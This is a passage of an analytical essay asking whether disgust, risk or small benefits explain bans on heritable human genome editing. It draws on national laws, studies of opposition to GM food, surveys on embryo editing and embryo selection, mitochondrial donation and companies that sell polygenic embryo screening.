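Other bans came later. Congress adopted the US budget clause in 2015, after a Chinese team reported serious errors in the first human embryos edited with CRISPR. Burundi's law dates from 2018 and Japan's guidelines from 2019. So many countries, but not all, show the first sign of disgust.

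Even where moral disgust is present, the ban may have had other causes, the most obvious being fear of experiments on children. The German government could not have obtained reliable data on edited children without allowing someone to create them, which it wanted to prevent. The federal justice ministry (Bundesministerium der Justiz) wrote in its 1986 discussion draft, *Diskussionsentwurf eines Gesetzes zum Schutz von Embryonen*, that criminal bans should apply only where they were indispensable, but also that the legislature should not wait before protecting especially important interests.

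General caution about medical experiments is also very common. The survey's tables include many rules unrelated to editing, such as Guinea's requirement that an ethics committee review health research and Egypt's constitutional ban on medical experiments without consent. Professional bodies kept using cautious language after CRISPR arrived. *Do CRISPR Germline Ethics Statements Cut It?* reviews statements by scientific and medical groups and finds that most opposed heritable editing "at the current time". That qualification suggests caution rather than disgust, because people who find something disgusting do not usually add that they might feel differently later.

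The 75 countries with bans did not all reach independent judgements. Copying between states explains some of the spread of the bans, though not why the first countries adopted them. Twenty-nine of the 75 share a single sentence, Article 13 of the Oviedo Convention. For about half of these, including Latvia, Romania and Turkey, the treaty is the only document in the tables that forbids heritable editing. Malta's law closely follows Germany's, including the maximum of five years in prison. Nigeria and Zambia have clauses very like South Africa's section 57, and Burundi's wording nearly matches that of Congolese research guidelines.

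A third possible explanation, that the bans are a by-product of disputes about abortion and embryos, fits some countries well but not others. Chile's law is meant to protect human life from conception, and Costa Rica prohibits all experiments on embryos. *Human Gene Editing* describes the debate about genome editing as still "embryo-centric". But concern for embryos cannot explain why the United Kingdom, China, Japan and India let scientists edit embryos but forbid anyone to start a pregnancy with them. An opponent of abortion would normally object more to destroying an embryo than to implanting it.

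Evidence from before the first experiments with CRISPR in human embryos also counts against this explanation. *International regulatory landscape and integration of corrective genome editing*, published in 2014, looked at 14 countries that allowed research on human embryonic stem cells, which scientists usually obtain by destroying embryos. Thirteen of them prohibited germline modification, and the other, the United States, regulated it through the FDA and its funding agency. Protecting embryos in laboratories was therefore not these governments' main concern.

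Heritable editing was also easy to ban because nobody was selling it. When a parliament forbade it in 1990, no clinic had to close and no patient lost a treatment. Several parliaments put the ban into a wider law on fertility medicine, where it may have attracted little attention.

Embryo testing shows that fear of eugenics does not always lead governments to ban a technique that clinics and patients want. Testing lets couples choose which of their embryos to implant, so it arguably resembles eugenics at least as closely as editing to prevent a disease does. Yet in a 2018 survey of 89 countries described by the National Academies, most of those that responded allowed testing for single-gene diseases. The British regulator has approved testing for more than 600 conditions, French medical centres decide case by case, and the United States has no federal limits on which conditions couples may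 test for. However, embryo testing is also much safer than editing, which gives governments less reason to ban it.

### Agreement between cultures

In the Forum exchange, the sceptic attributed the agreement between cultures to obvious dangers, and the commenter who linked to Miller's essay attributed it to shared psychology. Both overestimated how independently countries had reached that agreement. Many countries share a treaty or copied a neighbour's ban.

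But copying does not explain all of the agreement among the bans, and the rest needs another explanation. India, Iran, China, Canada and the Vatican did not join the Oviedo Convention, and their legal and religious traditions are very different. *Heritable Genome Editing in a Global Context* (Rosemann, Balen and colleagues, 2019) describes important differences around the world in values and in ethical and health care considerations.

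The texts support the sceptic on treatment, because governments with little else in common give similar reasons about risk. They give more support to the disgust explanation on enhancement, where France, India and Iran all object to eugenics without making the objection depend on safety. However, governments everywhere know what happened in Nazi Germany, and that history could have led legislators to distrust genetic programmes without being disgusted by them.

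These laws don't show how ordinary people feel about edited babies, but they suggest what might happen if editing became safe. *Global Governance of Human Genome Editing* (2021) found that all nations agreed heritable editing should not proceed yet, but predicted that they would probably diverge once it was shown to be safe and effective. Countries whose only stated objection is risk would then have to find another reason or change their laws.

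## Whether disgust explains public opposition to genetic modification

A government can cite risk in a law even when the voters who want that law feel disgust, so psychologists have tried to find out what ordinary people feel about genetic modification. Most of their work concerns food. Modified food should readily provoke disgust because people eat it, but it is a less certain guide to how people feel about modifying embryos. Still, several teams have argued for years over the same survey questions, and their dispute shows that the answer depends heavily on how researchers ask.

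### Opposition whatever the consequences

Scott, Inbar and Rozin (2016), in *Absolute Opposition to Genetically Modified Food*, describe a 2013 online survey of Americans who matched the national population in age, gender and income. Participants agreed or disagreed with four statements about genetically engineering plants and animals. One was "I do not oppose this." Another was that it should be banned "no matter how great the benefits and minor the risks from allowing it". The other two were that allowing a little was as wrong as allowing twice as much, and that the practice would be wrong even in a country where everyone accepted it.

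After the researchers removed people who failed attention checks or contradicted themselves, 803 remained. Of these, 64 per cent opposed genetic modification, and 71 per cent of the opponents wanted it banned whatever the risks and benefits. Scott and colleagues call this group absolutists, and their stated view is also known as consequence-insensitive opposition. They made up 46 per cent of the whole sample, so nearly half of Americans appeared to show the second sign of disgust, a wish to keep the ban even if the risk were zero.

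The participants also read short descriptions of someone eating a modified food, such as tomatoes with added genes to keep them fresh, and rated their disgust and anger from 1 to 9. Disgust ratings averaged 5.48 among absolutists, 4.42 among other opponents and 2.62 among supporters. Disgust distinguished the absolutists from the other opponents, while anger did not. When the researchers asked about fishing methods that kill dolphins, which 72 per cent opposed absolutely, only anger distinguished absolutists from other opponents. So people were not simply reporting disgust at anything they strongly condemned.

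However, disgust predicted support for legal restrictions, such as a ban on sales, much less well than perceived risk did. In a statistical model that also included perceived benefits and trust in institutions, perceived risk had a standardised weight of 0.55 and disgust only 0.12. These weights measure how strongly each factor is linked to support for restrictions when the others are held constant.

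Scott and colleagues think the lower figure understates the role of disgust, because people who find something repellent may judge it to be dangerous for that reason. In a model where disgust could also act by raising perceived risk, the total effect of disgust was 0.34. But that model assumes disgust comes before perceived risk, and someone who has read that modified tomatoes cause cancer might well find them disgusting as a result.

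### Whether absolutists care about harm

Gray and Schein (2016), in *No Absolutism Here*, analysed the same data and reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They argue that people condemn acts they perceive as harmful, whether or not scientists agree about the harm. Perceived risk was more strongly related to absolutists' views (a weight of 0.56) than to other people's (0.41), when the relationship should have been weaker if absolutists really ignored consequences. Disgust did not reliably predict which absolutists wanted restrictions after Gray and Schein controlled for risk and anger. They calculated that perceived harm explained 24 times as much of the variation as disgust in the full sample, and over 30 times as much among absolutists.

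They also doubted that the survey question measured what it seemed to. Most people would say that child prostitution should be illegal however great its benefits, but their reason would be that it harms children, and they would struggle to imagine what the benefits could be. Similarly, people who believe that modified food causes disease may agree to an unconditional ban without considering a world in which the food is safe.

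The original team replied that they had never claimed absolutists thought modified food was harmless. They defined absolutism as a refusal to make trade-offs, and people often refuse because they think the harm is so bad. The example of child prostitution therefore fitted their definition well.

They also disputed Gray and Schein's arithmetic. Disgust and perceived risk tend to rise together, and Gray and Schein's method attributed nearly all of the overlap to risk. When the original team divided the overlap between the two, risk accounted for 30 per cent of the variation in support for restrictions and disgust for 8 per cent, a ratio of about four to one rather than 24 to one. Disgust remained better than risk at distinguishing absolutists from other opponents, which Gray and Schein had largely accepted.

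In both analyses, therefore, perceived danger predicts whether someone wants modified food restricted better than disgust does. Neither analysis can show whether disgust caused the belief in danger, because the participants answered every question in one sitting.

A better test would be to change what people believe about the consequences and see whether their opposition changes. Scott and colleagues tried something like this in a pilot study with 355 people recruited online. Some read ten arguments for modified food, including that it could prevent blindness among poor people who lack vitamin A, before answering the questions about a ban. The others answered the questions first. Absolute opposition was 29 per cent among those who had read the arguments and 35 per cent among those who had not, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Absolutists may not care about benefits, or they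 may not have believed in these benefits, since they rated the arguments as unpersuasive.

### Disgusted or creeped out

Another dispute concerned the word "disgusting", which English speakers apply to many things that do not make them feel sick. Royzman, Cusimano and Leeman (2017), in *What lies beneath?*, tried to separate the word's different meanings. In two sessions three weeks apart, 130 students rated their reactions to seven unpleasant situations, such as touching someone's bloody cut or stepping in dog mess. In one session they rated how disgusting each situation was, and in the other they rated more specific reactions, including nausea, gagging, loss of appetite and feeling "creeped out". Three weeks after the second session, they filled in what looked like an unrelated political survey, which asked whether they wanted genetically modified food, nuclear power and embryonic stem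 cell research restricted no matter how great the benefits or small the risks.

Students who found the situations more "disgusting" were somewhat more likely to want absolute restrictions on modified food, with a correlation of 0.25. The correlation was the same for feeling creeped out, but only 0.03 for nausea, gagging and loss of appetite combined. Most of the 42 students who were asked what "creeped out" meant to them connected it with unease about a possible threat, which is closer to fear than to disgust.

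The study is also slightly more relevant to human embryos than the others. Students who wanted absolute restrictions on modified food tended to want them on nuclear power and embryonic stem cell research too. Nausea and gagging had essentially no correlation with opposition to stem cell research. A general unease about new technology would explain this pattern better than a reaction to contaminated food, since nuclear power has nothing to do with food. But the students came from one American university, and even the stronger correlations were modest.

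Inbar and Scott objected in *People respond to GM food with disgust more than fear* (2018) that Royzman and colleagues had defined disgust too narrowly. People catch diseases through their skin as well as their mouths, so someone disgusted by a bloody cut may want to back away from it without gagging. They also argued that feeling creeped out by sores or cockroaches may come from the same urge to avoid infection and have little to do with fear.

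In a direct test of reactions to modified food, 1,559 people in the United States, Germany and France read about someone eating a modified apple and someone eating modified salmon. They chose the face that best matched their reaction from pictures showing fear, disgust, anger or no emotion. For the apple, 23 per cent chose disgust and 19 per cent chose fear. For the salmon, 31 per cent chose disgust and 20 per cent chose fear. Disgust was also rated higher than fear on a nine-point scale, but by no more than half a point.

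The choice of faces left out milder feelings such as worry. In *Measurement is the core disgust problem*, Cusimano, Royzman and colleagues (2018) tested how much the answer options mattered by randomly dividing 922 people into three groups. Everyone thought about genetically engineering plants and animals for food, but each group described its reaction in a different way.

| How people could answer | Everyone in the group | Absolutists only |
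|---|---|---|
| Choose "angry" or "disgusted" | 62% chose "disgusted" | 73% |
| Choose one of 12 feelings, including "neutral" | 3% chose "grossed out" | 7% |
| Write freely | 2% used a word for disgust | 4% |

In the group that had to choose between anger and disgust, with no option to say they felt nothing, 54 per cent of the people who did not oppose modified food picked disgust. Among absolutists who were given 12 options, 27 per cent chose "suspicious" and 22 per cent chose "worried".

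The comparison probably understates disgust, because the longer list offered "grossed out", which has a narrower meaning than "disgusted", and because any single feeling will attract fewer people when there are 12 to choose from. People who answered in their own words seldom mentioned emotions. The few absolutists who did were about as likely to use a word for disgust as one for worry, but only four people used words for disgust. Still, 60 per cent of the absolutists in this group wrote only about harm and risk, so if disgust was behind their opposition, most of them did not say so.

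### Asking people to imagine safe food

None of these studies shows what opponents would want if modified food were safe. *Is Opposition to Genetically Modified Food "Morally Absolutist"?* reports five studies of this question. Most people who seemed to oppose modified food absolutely either did not understand the statement about banning it regardless of risks and benefits, or could not give a valid answer to it. When the researchers clarified the statement and screened out people who could not validly answer, absolute opposition fell almost to zero. When they helped opponents imagine a world in which modified food was safe and useful, most were willing to welcome it.

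Some participants in the original survey appear to have been confused. Fifty-six agreed both that they did not oppose genetic modification and that it should be banned whatever its benefits, and Scott and colleagues excluded them. Many Americans would also have found it hard to accept the premise that the product was safe. In a poll that Scott and colleagues cite, only 37 per cent of the public thought modified food was safe to eat, compared with 88 per cent of scientists. People asked to suppose that the risks are minor may keep thinking about the risks they believe in.

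But screening could also remove real absolutists. *Climate solution or corporate co-optation?*, a paper on views of agricultural gene editing in the United States and Canada, proposes that some people regard the technology as a taboo trade-off and reject the very idea of choosing. A researcher might easily mistake this refusal for a failure to understand the question. The true share of absolutists among opponents may therefore be above the near-zero figure, though probably far below 71 per cent.

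Most opponents would welcome modified food if it were safe and useful, which is harder to reconcile with disgust. If modified food disgusted them the way the drink touched by a sterile cockroach disgusted people, imagining that the food was safe should have made little difference.

### France, Germany and the United States

Inbar, Scott and Rozin (2025) put the original question to nationally representative samples from three countries, with 1,599 participants in total, in *Moral Opposition to Genetically Engineered Food*. Among opponents, 81 per cent in the United States, 87 per cent in Germany and 93 per cent in France wanted a ban regardless of risks and benefits. The researchers' 2019 conference slides, *In Europe and the United States, Most GE Food Opposition is Moral*, give matching figures for each country as a whole.

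| Country | Did not oppose | Opposed, depending on consequences | Opposed whatever the consequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 35% | 12% | 53% |
| Germany | 17% | 10% | 73% |
| France | 9% | 6% | 85% |

The match suggests that the researchers collected the data in 2019 or earlier, so the 2025 publication date does not mean that opposition has lasted until now. The study also uses the wording that the five studies had criticised.

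The study does add evidence that people who agree with this wording differ from other opponents. They cared more about the issue, were less willing to eat modified food, were more willing to campaign against it, and were more likely to say that the amount made no difference. According to *Repugnance and consequence-insensitivity (in connection to opposition to genetically-engineered food)* (2025), a blog post that quotes the study, the researchers added questions about whether it was offensive or wrong to put a price on allowing the practice. These questions test for a sacred value, which someone can hold without feeling disgust, as many people do about votes.

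*Genetically Engineered Foods and Moral Absolutism* (Jauernig, Uhl and Waldhof, 2023), a German study, compared opponents and supporters of genetic modification in a survey of 636 people. It gave supporters the reverse of the opponents' statements, such as that modified plants should be allowed however great the risks and small the benefits. Opponents were more absolutist than supporters and more willing to donate to an organisation that shared their view.

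If absolutism came only from careless reading, supporters should have made the same mistake as often as opponents. But agreeing with the opponents' statement means giving up benefits, whereas agreeing with the supporters' means accepting any danger. A cautious person with no moral objection to genetic modification might therefore find the opponents' statement much easier to accept.

### From food to embryos

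Disgust at eating something is less relevant to embryo editing than to genetically modified food, but editing might provoke the disgust at bodily violations that Russell and Giner-Sorolla describe. Parents can also see more easily what editing might be for, since a couple may badly want a child without Tay-Sachs, while few shoppers need a tomato that stays fresh longer.

A person might object to germline editing because it involves handling embryos or because descendants will inherit the changes, so surveys have to separate these objections. To do this, Critchley, Nicol and colleagues (2019), in *Predicting Public Attitudes Toward Gene Editing of Germlines*, asked 1,004 Australians how far they approved of editing embryos, eggs or sperm, and ordinary body cells. Participants considered each for five purposes, including preventing human disease, research and improving human appearance.

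The researchers treated any difference in approval between editing body cells and editing eggs or sperm as concern about heredity. They treated a further drop in approval for editing embryos as moral concern, since heredity could not account for it. Moral concern had the stronger effect and appeared for every human purpose, while concern about heredity affected attitudes only to editing for human health and human research. Even so, the Australians were generally comfortable with editing embryos for research or to improve health.

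This is some evidence against the idea that people are mainly disgusted by eugenics. Eugenics was about what people would pass on, so anyone repelled by it should object particularly to heritable improvements in appearance. Yet appearance was one of the purposes for which heritability made no clear difference to approval. The results fit better with unease about using embryos, which may come from religious belief or from a view about when life begins. They do not rule out disgust, because the researchers inferred moral concern from levels of approval and did not measure feelings.

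Religion seems to explain less of the opposition than one might expect. In a 2026 survey of 4,939 US adults, Solomon and colleagues found only small differences between religious groups in support for gene editing. If people objected mainly because editing defiles something sacred, groups with different teachings about embryos and creation should disagree more. However, there may still be large differences within groups, for instance between people who attend services every week and people who never go.

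### Treatment and enhancement

The purpose of editing makes a much larger difference. In the Pew Research Center's *Public Views of Gene Editing for Babies Depend on How It Would Be Used* (2018), 72 per cent of Americans surveyed said it would be appropriate to change a baby's genetic characteristics to treat a serious disease the baby would have at birth, and 60 per cent said the same about reducing the risk of a serious disease later in life. Only 19 per cent approved of making the baby more intelligent.

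Each case would involve altering an embryo. If people felt that editing contaminated the embryo or the resulting child, they should feel that way even when there is a good reason to edit. The 53-point gap is therefore strong evidence against a general disgust at editing. People may still be disgusted by enhancement, which is closer to what the Forum commenter meant by disgust at eugenics.

People who only weigh risks and benefits would also support editing more for treating disease than for enhancement. A baby with a fatal disease could gain a lot from a risky procedure, while a healthy baby could be injured for little gain. Support also fell from 72 to 60 per cent when the disease was only a possibility later in life, as one would expect if people cared about the size of the benefit. Some opponents of enhancement may share Zoloth's worry about inequality without feeling revulsion at the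 children.

These explanations predict different answers to a question about perfectly safe enhancement. People who object to the risk should drop their opposition, and people who worry about inequality should drop theirs if enhancement were also free to everyone. People who are disgusted should still object. Pew did not ask its participants to assume that editing was safe, so its figures cannot distinguish between these explanations. Adding the words "assume there is no risk" would not be enough, because many people seem to have misread a similar statement about food. Researchers would need to check that participants accepted the assumption, and then let them describe their feelings without limiting them to two or three emotions.

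The question matters less for treatment, because most Americans in the Pew survey approved of it without any promise that it was safe. Few of them can have regarded the editing itself as unthinkable. But approval depended partly on how the technique would be developed. When Pew asked about testing on human embryos, 65 per cent said this would be taking medical technology too far. As in the Australian survey, people seemed to object more to using embryos than to changing what a child inherits.

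### Opinion and law

Public opinion does not reliably translate into law. Nearly half of the Americans in the 2013 survey said modified food should be banned whatever the consequences, but Scott and colleagues point out that many packaged foods sold in the United States contain modified maize and soya. Many of these respondents probably eat them, often without knowing. By contrast, Jauernig and colleagues describe modified crops as almost absent from the European Union. German law has heavily restricted them since 1990, when Germany also banned germline editing.

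Opposition was higher in Germany and France than in the United States, which may help explain why European rules are stricter. The rules may also have increased opposition, because people who have lived for decades in a country that restricts modified food could reasonably conclude that something is wrong with it.

By 2018 most American adults thought it appropriate to edit a baby's genes to treat a serious disease, but the US budget clause adopted in 2015 still prevented anyone from starting a trial. Widespread disgust at medical editing is therefore unlikely to be why the ban survived. This does not prove that voters wanted the clause repealed, since people can think a treatment appropriate in principle and still want doctors to wait.

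The legislators may have felt differently. Members of parliament who passed the early bans knew more about the proposals than most voters did, and some had strong views about embryos or the history of eugenics. Surveys done decades later cannot show what they felt. A minority that cares intensely can also have more influence than a majority with a mild preference, particularly on a subject that most people rarely think about. In the food surveys, the people who refused to weigh consequences were the most willing to campaign.

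## Whether small benefits explain the refusal better

A few people with strong feelings can keep a technique illegal fairly easily if hardly anyone wants to use it. The sceptic in the Forum exchange thought the feelings were unnecessary, because germline editing offers so little and can go so badly wrong that any sensible government would refuse it.

The sceptic imagined a country that edited embryos to make people more intelligent. It would wait 20 or 30 years for the first children to grow up, and they might be only marginally smarter. AI, by contrast, already seemed to the sceptic to pay for itself within a year. Any mistake that doctors missed in an embryo could also leave a person disabled for life and needing care that costs millions. The sceptic thought that only a government could afford this liability and that governments move slowly, but the liability has not deterred Origin Genomics.

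The science supports the sceptic's low estimate of the gains from enhancement. The National Academies point out that hundreds or thousands of genetic variants influence height and cognitive ability, so editing one would do very little. Some single genes have larger effects, but changing them could also do harm. Disabling the CCR5 gene partly protects people from HIV but may make them more vulnerable to other illnesses. A change that raises the number of red blood cells might improve an athlete's endurance but also cause blood clots.

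When the aim is to prevent disease, the benefit of editing is small for a different reason. Most couples can use embryo testing instead, which leaves the embryo's DNA unchanged and so carries no risk of an off-target edit.

### The arithmetic of embryo testing

People have two copies of most genes and pass on one of them at random. One faulty copy is enough to cause a dominant disease. If one parent has a single faulty copy and the other has none, each embryo has a 1 in 2 chance of inheriting the disease. The chance that all *n* embryos inherit it is (1/2)ⁿ. With five embryos, that is 1 in 32, or about 3 per cent.

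A recessive disease occurs when both copies of a gene are faulty, and people with only one faulty copy are healthy carriers. If two carriers have children, each embryo has a 1 in 4 chance of inheriting the disease. If both parents have the disease, neither has a healthy copy to pass on, so all their embryos will inherit the disease and testing cannot help them.

| Parents | Chance that an embryo has the disease | Chance that all five do |
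|---|---|---|
| Both are carriers of the same recessive disease | 1 in 4 | 1 in 1,024 |
| One has one copy of a dominant disease gene | 1 in 2 | 1 in 32 |
| Both have one copy of the same dominant disease gene | 3 in 4 | About 1 in 4 |
| Both have the same recessive disease | Certain | Certain |

Clinics do somewhat worse than this because they do not always have five embryos to test. Viotti, Victor and colleagues (2019), in *Estimating Demand for Germline Genome Editing*, report an average of 4.2 embryos per cycle at their fertility clinic in California. They also cite a large study in which 7.1 per cent of the cycles tested for single-gene diseases produced no genetically normal embryo. The National Academies put the failure rate higher, at 10 to 20 per cent of cycles in which at least one embryo survives long enough for testing. A couple whose first cycle fails can try again, but each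 attempt is expensive and physically hard on the woman.

Editing would not clearly help these couples. Scientists currently have to edit at the single-cell stage to avoid mosaicism, and they cannot test a single cell without destroying it. They would therefore have to edit every embryo, including the healthy ones. The National Academies consider this unacceptable for the first trials, because it could expose a child to the risks of editing without any possible benefit. The clinic would also have to test the embryos afterwards to check that the edit had worked, so the cost of editing would come on top of the cost of testing.

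### Couples who have no alternative

The National Academies estimate that more than a million couples worldwide risk passing on a serious single-gene disease but can also produce embryos without it. Far fewer couples can produce only affected embryos, which the academies' report explains with simple population genetics.

Let *q* be the proportion of copies of a gene in a population that cause a disease. If the disease is recessive, a person has it with probability *q*². If people choose partners at random, both members of a couple have it with probability *q*⁴. A typical *q* for a serious recessive disease is 0.0045, which gives about 4 couples in 10 billion. For a dominant disease, all the embryos inherit it if either parent has two faulty copies, which happens in about 2*q*² of couples. Serious dominant genes are much rarer, with *q* around 0.00002, which gives about 8 couples in 10 billion.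 If 100 genes were like this, the total would be about 4 to 8 couples in every 100 million.

Nobody knows how many couples would need editing to avoid passing on an inherited disease. The number is higher where a disease is common or where relatives often marry. The National Academies estimate that India has between 70 and 200 couples in which both partners have beta-thalassaemia, a serious blood disorder, and that Malaysia has about 10. Sub-Saharan Africa may have hundreds or thousands of couples in which both partners have sickle cell disease. In the United States, Viotti and colleagues expect fewer than a dozen births a year for which editing would be the only way to avoid a common inherited disease. For cystic fibrosis, they expect one about every 15 years. By contrast, their figures imply that American clinics test embryos for single-gene diseases in roughly 9,300 IVF cycles a year.

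The small number of people who need germline editing explains well why so few patients campaign against the bans. It explains less well why governments passed them, since governments do not usually threaten doctors with prison for offering a treatment that few people need. Couples with no alternative would gain most, so a government that weighed only harms and benefits might have made an exception for them, but few have. The risk to the child partly explains this, because an exception is of little use until the technique is safe enough to try.

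### Technologies that met similar objections

If disgust were enough to stop a technology, it should have stopped other reproductive technologies that people found repellent, even those that proved very useful. The table compares four of them.

| Technology | Early reaction | Benefit | Law | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IVF | Most Americans objected in 1969 | A child for couples who cannot conceive | Legal and widely available, often under licence | Routine |
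| Mitochondrial donation | Critics spoke of "three-parent babies" | A related child with a much lower risk of severe disease | Legal in the UK and Australia; prohibited in the US | Eight UK births reported in 2025 |
| Embryo selection for complex traits | Approval for health, much less for traits such as intelligence | Disputed, and probably a few IQ points at most | No US federal limits; UK and France allow testing only for serious conditions | On sale in the US |
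| Reproductive cloning | Widespread condemnation after the cloning of Dolly the sheep | A genetic copy, which few people need | Prohibited in many countries | No confirmed birth |

Opinion about IVF changed quickly. *Public views on polygenic screening of embryos* (Meyer, Tan and colleagues, 2023) notes that the American Medical Association once called for a moratorium on IVF research and that most Americans in a 1969 Harris poll objected to the technique. In 1978, a month after the first IVF birth, another Harris poll found that over 60 per cent supported it and would consider using it. In Meyer and colleagues' own survey, only 6 per cent of Americans called IVF morally wrong.

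Infertile couples wanted children as much in 1969 as in 1978, so the size of the benefit had not changed. But by 1978 people had seen a healthy baby born through IVF and knew the benefit was real. If the early objectors did feel disgust, the change in opinion is evidence that disgust alone does not produce a lasting ban. The polls recorded their opposition but not their emotions, and some may have feared that the babies would be deformed.

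Condemnation of human cloning has lasted, from UNESCO's declaration in 1997 to China's criminal law in 2021, but either disgust or small benefits could explain it. Cloning often fails in animals, and very few people could have a related child only by cloning themselves, so someone who weighed the risks and benefits would ban it too.

### Mitochondrial donation

Mitochondrial donation is the closest comparison to germline editing, because girls who inherit the donated DNA will pass it on to their own children. Mitochondria supply cells with energy and have a small amount of their own DNA, which children inherit only from their mothers. Faults in this DNA can cause blindness, heart failure and early death. Some women have a fault in every copy of their mitochondrial DNA. Like a couple who both have the same recessive disease, they can't avoid passing it on by testing their embryos, because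 all of the embryos will have it.

In the version British doctors use, they fertilise an egg from the mother and another from a donor, then replace the nuclear DNA in the donor's fertilised egg with the nuclear DNA from the mother's. The child gets about 0.02 per cent of its DNA from the donor and the rest from its parents. According to LiFO's *Οκτώ μωρά στο Ηνωμένο Βασίλειο γεννήθηκαν με DNA από τρία άτομα*, a Greek news report, scientists dispute the phrase "three-parent babies" because the donor's share does not affect inherited characteristics.

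*Mitochondrial Donation within a Reproductive Care Pathway for mtDNA Disease* (McFarland, Hyslop and colleagues, 2025) describes the first results from the clinic in Newcastle. The British regulator considers each woman's case separately, and it had approved all 32 applications it had decided. Eight children had been born, all healthy at birth. One later developed a form of epilepsy that went away without treatment, and another had high blood fats and an abnormal heart rhythm, both of which doctors treated successfully. All eight were developing normally, although the oldest was only five.

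The treatment does not remove all the faulty DNA. Hyslop, Blakely and colleagues (2025) report in *Mitochondrial Donation and PGT to Reduce Risk of Mitochondrial DNA Disease* that the mothers' faulty type ranged from undetectable to 16 per cent of the mitochondrial DNA in the children's blood, which is below the level that normally causes disease. But the mother's type can increase later. It took over completely in about a fifth of the stem cell lines grown from such embryos. In an earlier trial of a related method, one baby had 40 to 60 per cent of the mother's type. Costa-Borges and Wells (2026) write in *Revisiting the promise and pitfalls of mitochondrial replacement therapies* that recent data still raise questions about how reliably these methods prevent disease.

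Parliament permitted mitochondrial donation, a heritable change that critics had mocked as unnatural, to help a few dozen women and before anyone could promise that it would work. This weakens the disgust explanation, but it also weakens the sceptic's. If so few potential patients were enough to change British law on mitochondria, a shortage of patients cannot be the main reason Britain still forbids germline editing. The benefit to each family may matter more than the number of families. The two procedures also carry different risks. Mitochondrial donation replaces faulty DNA with DNA that already works in a healthy woman, and it offers parents no obvious way to choose a child's looks or intelligence, so a legislator who feared eugenics could vote for it without much worry.

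Other countries have been less willing. *Current state of the art in the transmission of mitochondrial DNA* says that only the United Kingdom and Australia have legally regulated the method used in Newcastle. In the latest update from the Mito Foundation, a patient charity, Australia's programme was still waiting for its first licence and expected to start recruiting in late 2026. UA.News' *New UK data raise questions about MRT risks* notes that the United States prohibits the technique. American families with mitochondrial disease would benefit as much as British ones, so the benefit cannot explain why the two countries chose differently.

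### Selling embryo selection for intelligence

If disgust at eugenics were the main reason for banning germline editing, it ought to hinder companies that help parents select embryos for intelligence. At least four companies now offer polygenic embryo selection, according to Live Science's *New tech allows parents to 'score' IVF embryos for desirable traits*. A polygenic score adds up the small effects of thousands of genetic variants to predict a trait or disease risk. The company scores each embryo from an IVF cycle, and the parents choose which one to implant. Stein (2026) reports in *These companies help parents try to pick their babies' traits* that one of the four, Herasight, screens for height, longevity and IQ.

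Another, Nucleus Genomics, advertised in the New York subway with the slogan "Have Your Best Baby" and a banner stating that IQ is 50 per cent genetic. Freedom Bunker's *AI Designer Babies?* (2026) reports that the transit authority rejected two lines about the child's sex, "Have a girl" and "Have a boy". The advertisements that ran still openly encouraged parents to select children for intelligence.

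The benefit on offer is modest and uncertain. In September 2026 Nucleus claimed a gap of 14.3 IQ points between the highest- and lowest-scoring embryos in a batch of ten. Parents choosing without the score would not usually end up with the lowest-scoring embryo, so a fairer comparison is between the highest-scoring embryo and an average one. By the company's figures, that gain is about 7 points with ten embryos and 5 with five. A 2019 study in *Cell* estimated gains of about 3 and 2.5 points, respectively. Nucleus tested its score on siblings of European ancestry, and according to Live Science, such scores work poorly for people whose ancestry differs from that of the training population.

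Professional bodies have criticised these services mainly for not working. An advertising watchdog recommended that Nucleus stop implying it could accurately identify the smartest embryo, and Nucleus said it would appeal. In December 2025 the American Society for Reproductive Medicine called polygenic screening "a nascent and unproven technology" that clinics should not use yet. Neither criticism would apply to a test that worked. Other critics object to the purpose of the tests. Fechtel (2026) accuses the companies of pressing parents to help their children compete from the first moments of life, in *Is Your Embryo Harvard Material?*

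American law therefore allows a company to sell selection for intelligence while it blocks a trial of editing to prevent Tay-Sachs. Disgust at eugenics does not easily explain this, since choosing embryos for intelligence is much closer to what eugenicists wanted. But the United States regulates fertility clinics unusually lightly, and its legislators may simply not have acted. The National Academies describe stricter rules elsewhere. Mexico forbids embryo testing except to reduce serious diseases or defects, and France allows it only for particularly serious, incurable conditions. In those countries the law treats selection and editing for enhancement alike, as we would expect if legislators were disgusted by eugenics or merely disapproved of it.

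### The same goal by two methods

Meyer and colleagues compared attitudes to embryo selection and gene editing in a January 2022 survey of 6,823 people, a sample representative of the United States. They randomly assigned each person to answer questions about polygenic embryo selection, gene editing, or a preparation course for the SAT, a college admissions test. In one question, they asked whether the service was morally acceptable, morally wrong or not a moral issue, and described selection and editing as possible for both medical and non-medical traits.

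The other question was how likely people were to use the service to improve their child's chances of attending one of the top 100 colleges, assuming it was free and would raise those chances from 3 to 5 per cent. For selection and editing, they were also to assume that the procedure was safe and that they were already having IVF.

| Service | No moral objection | Average stated likelihood of using it | More likely than not to use it |
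|---|---|---|---|
| Gene editing | 41% | 34% | 28% |
| Embryo selection | 58% | 43% | 38% |
| SAT course | 76% | 69% | 68% |

People count as having no objection if they said a service was acceptable or was not a moral issue. The remaining 59 per cent for editing includes people who were unsure, so fewer than 59 per cent thought editing was wrong.

Both genetic services had the same purpose, so disgust at eugenics cannot easily account for the 17-point gap between them. Something about changing an embryo's DNA must have bothered people more than choosing between embryos. People may have felt that editing is unnatural, or felt the disgust at bodily violations that Russell and Giner-Sorolla describe. But they may also have doubted that editing was really safe, as many did with modified food. Meyer and colleagues also described editing as a future technology and selection as one already on the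 market, and suggest that people might become more positive about editing if it became available.

More than a quarter of the people asked about editing said they would probably edit an embryo for only two extra percentage points. They would be unlikely to say this if they found editing revolting, although a survey answer doesn't commit them to acting on it. Willingness to use a service was also 4 or 5 percentage points higher when the researchers told people that 90 per cent of parents used it than when they said 10 per cent did. This suggests that reluctance might weaken slightly as a technique spreads.

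*Singaporean attitudes to cognitive enhancement* reports a survey of 1,438 people about the same three services. Thirty-one per cent called gene editing morally wrong, compared with 20 per cent for embryo selection and 4 per cent for test preparation. Singaporeans were more willing than Americans to use both genetic services. More people thus objected to editing than to selection in two quite different societies, but in Singapore only a minority condemned either one.

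The review *Screening embryos for polygenic disease risk* describes a US survey in which 72 to 77 per cent approved of selecting embryos for health conditions but only 30 to 36 per cent approved of selecting for traits. Eugenics was among the respondents' main concerns. In *Public Attitudes, Interests, and Concerns Regarding Polygenic Embryo Screening*, Furrer, Barlevy and colleagues (2024) found that approval was lower when people read about such concerns at the start of a survey instead of at the end. Most of the change was towards uncertainty, and disapproval rose only slightly. If people had felt strong disgust at eugenics, reading about it would probably have moved them to outright opposition.

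### When disgust could still tip the balance

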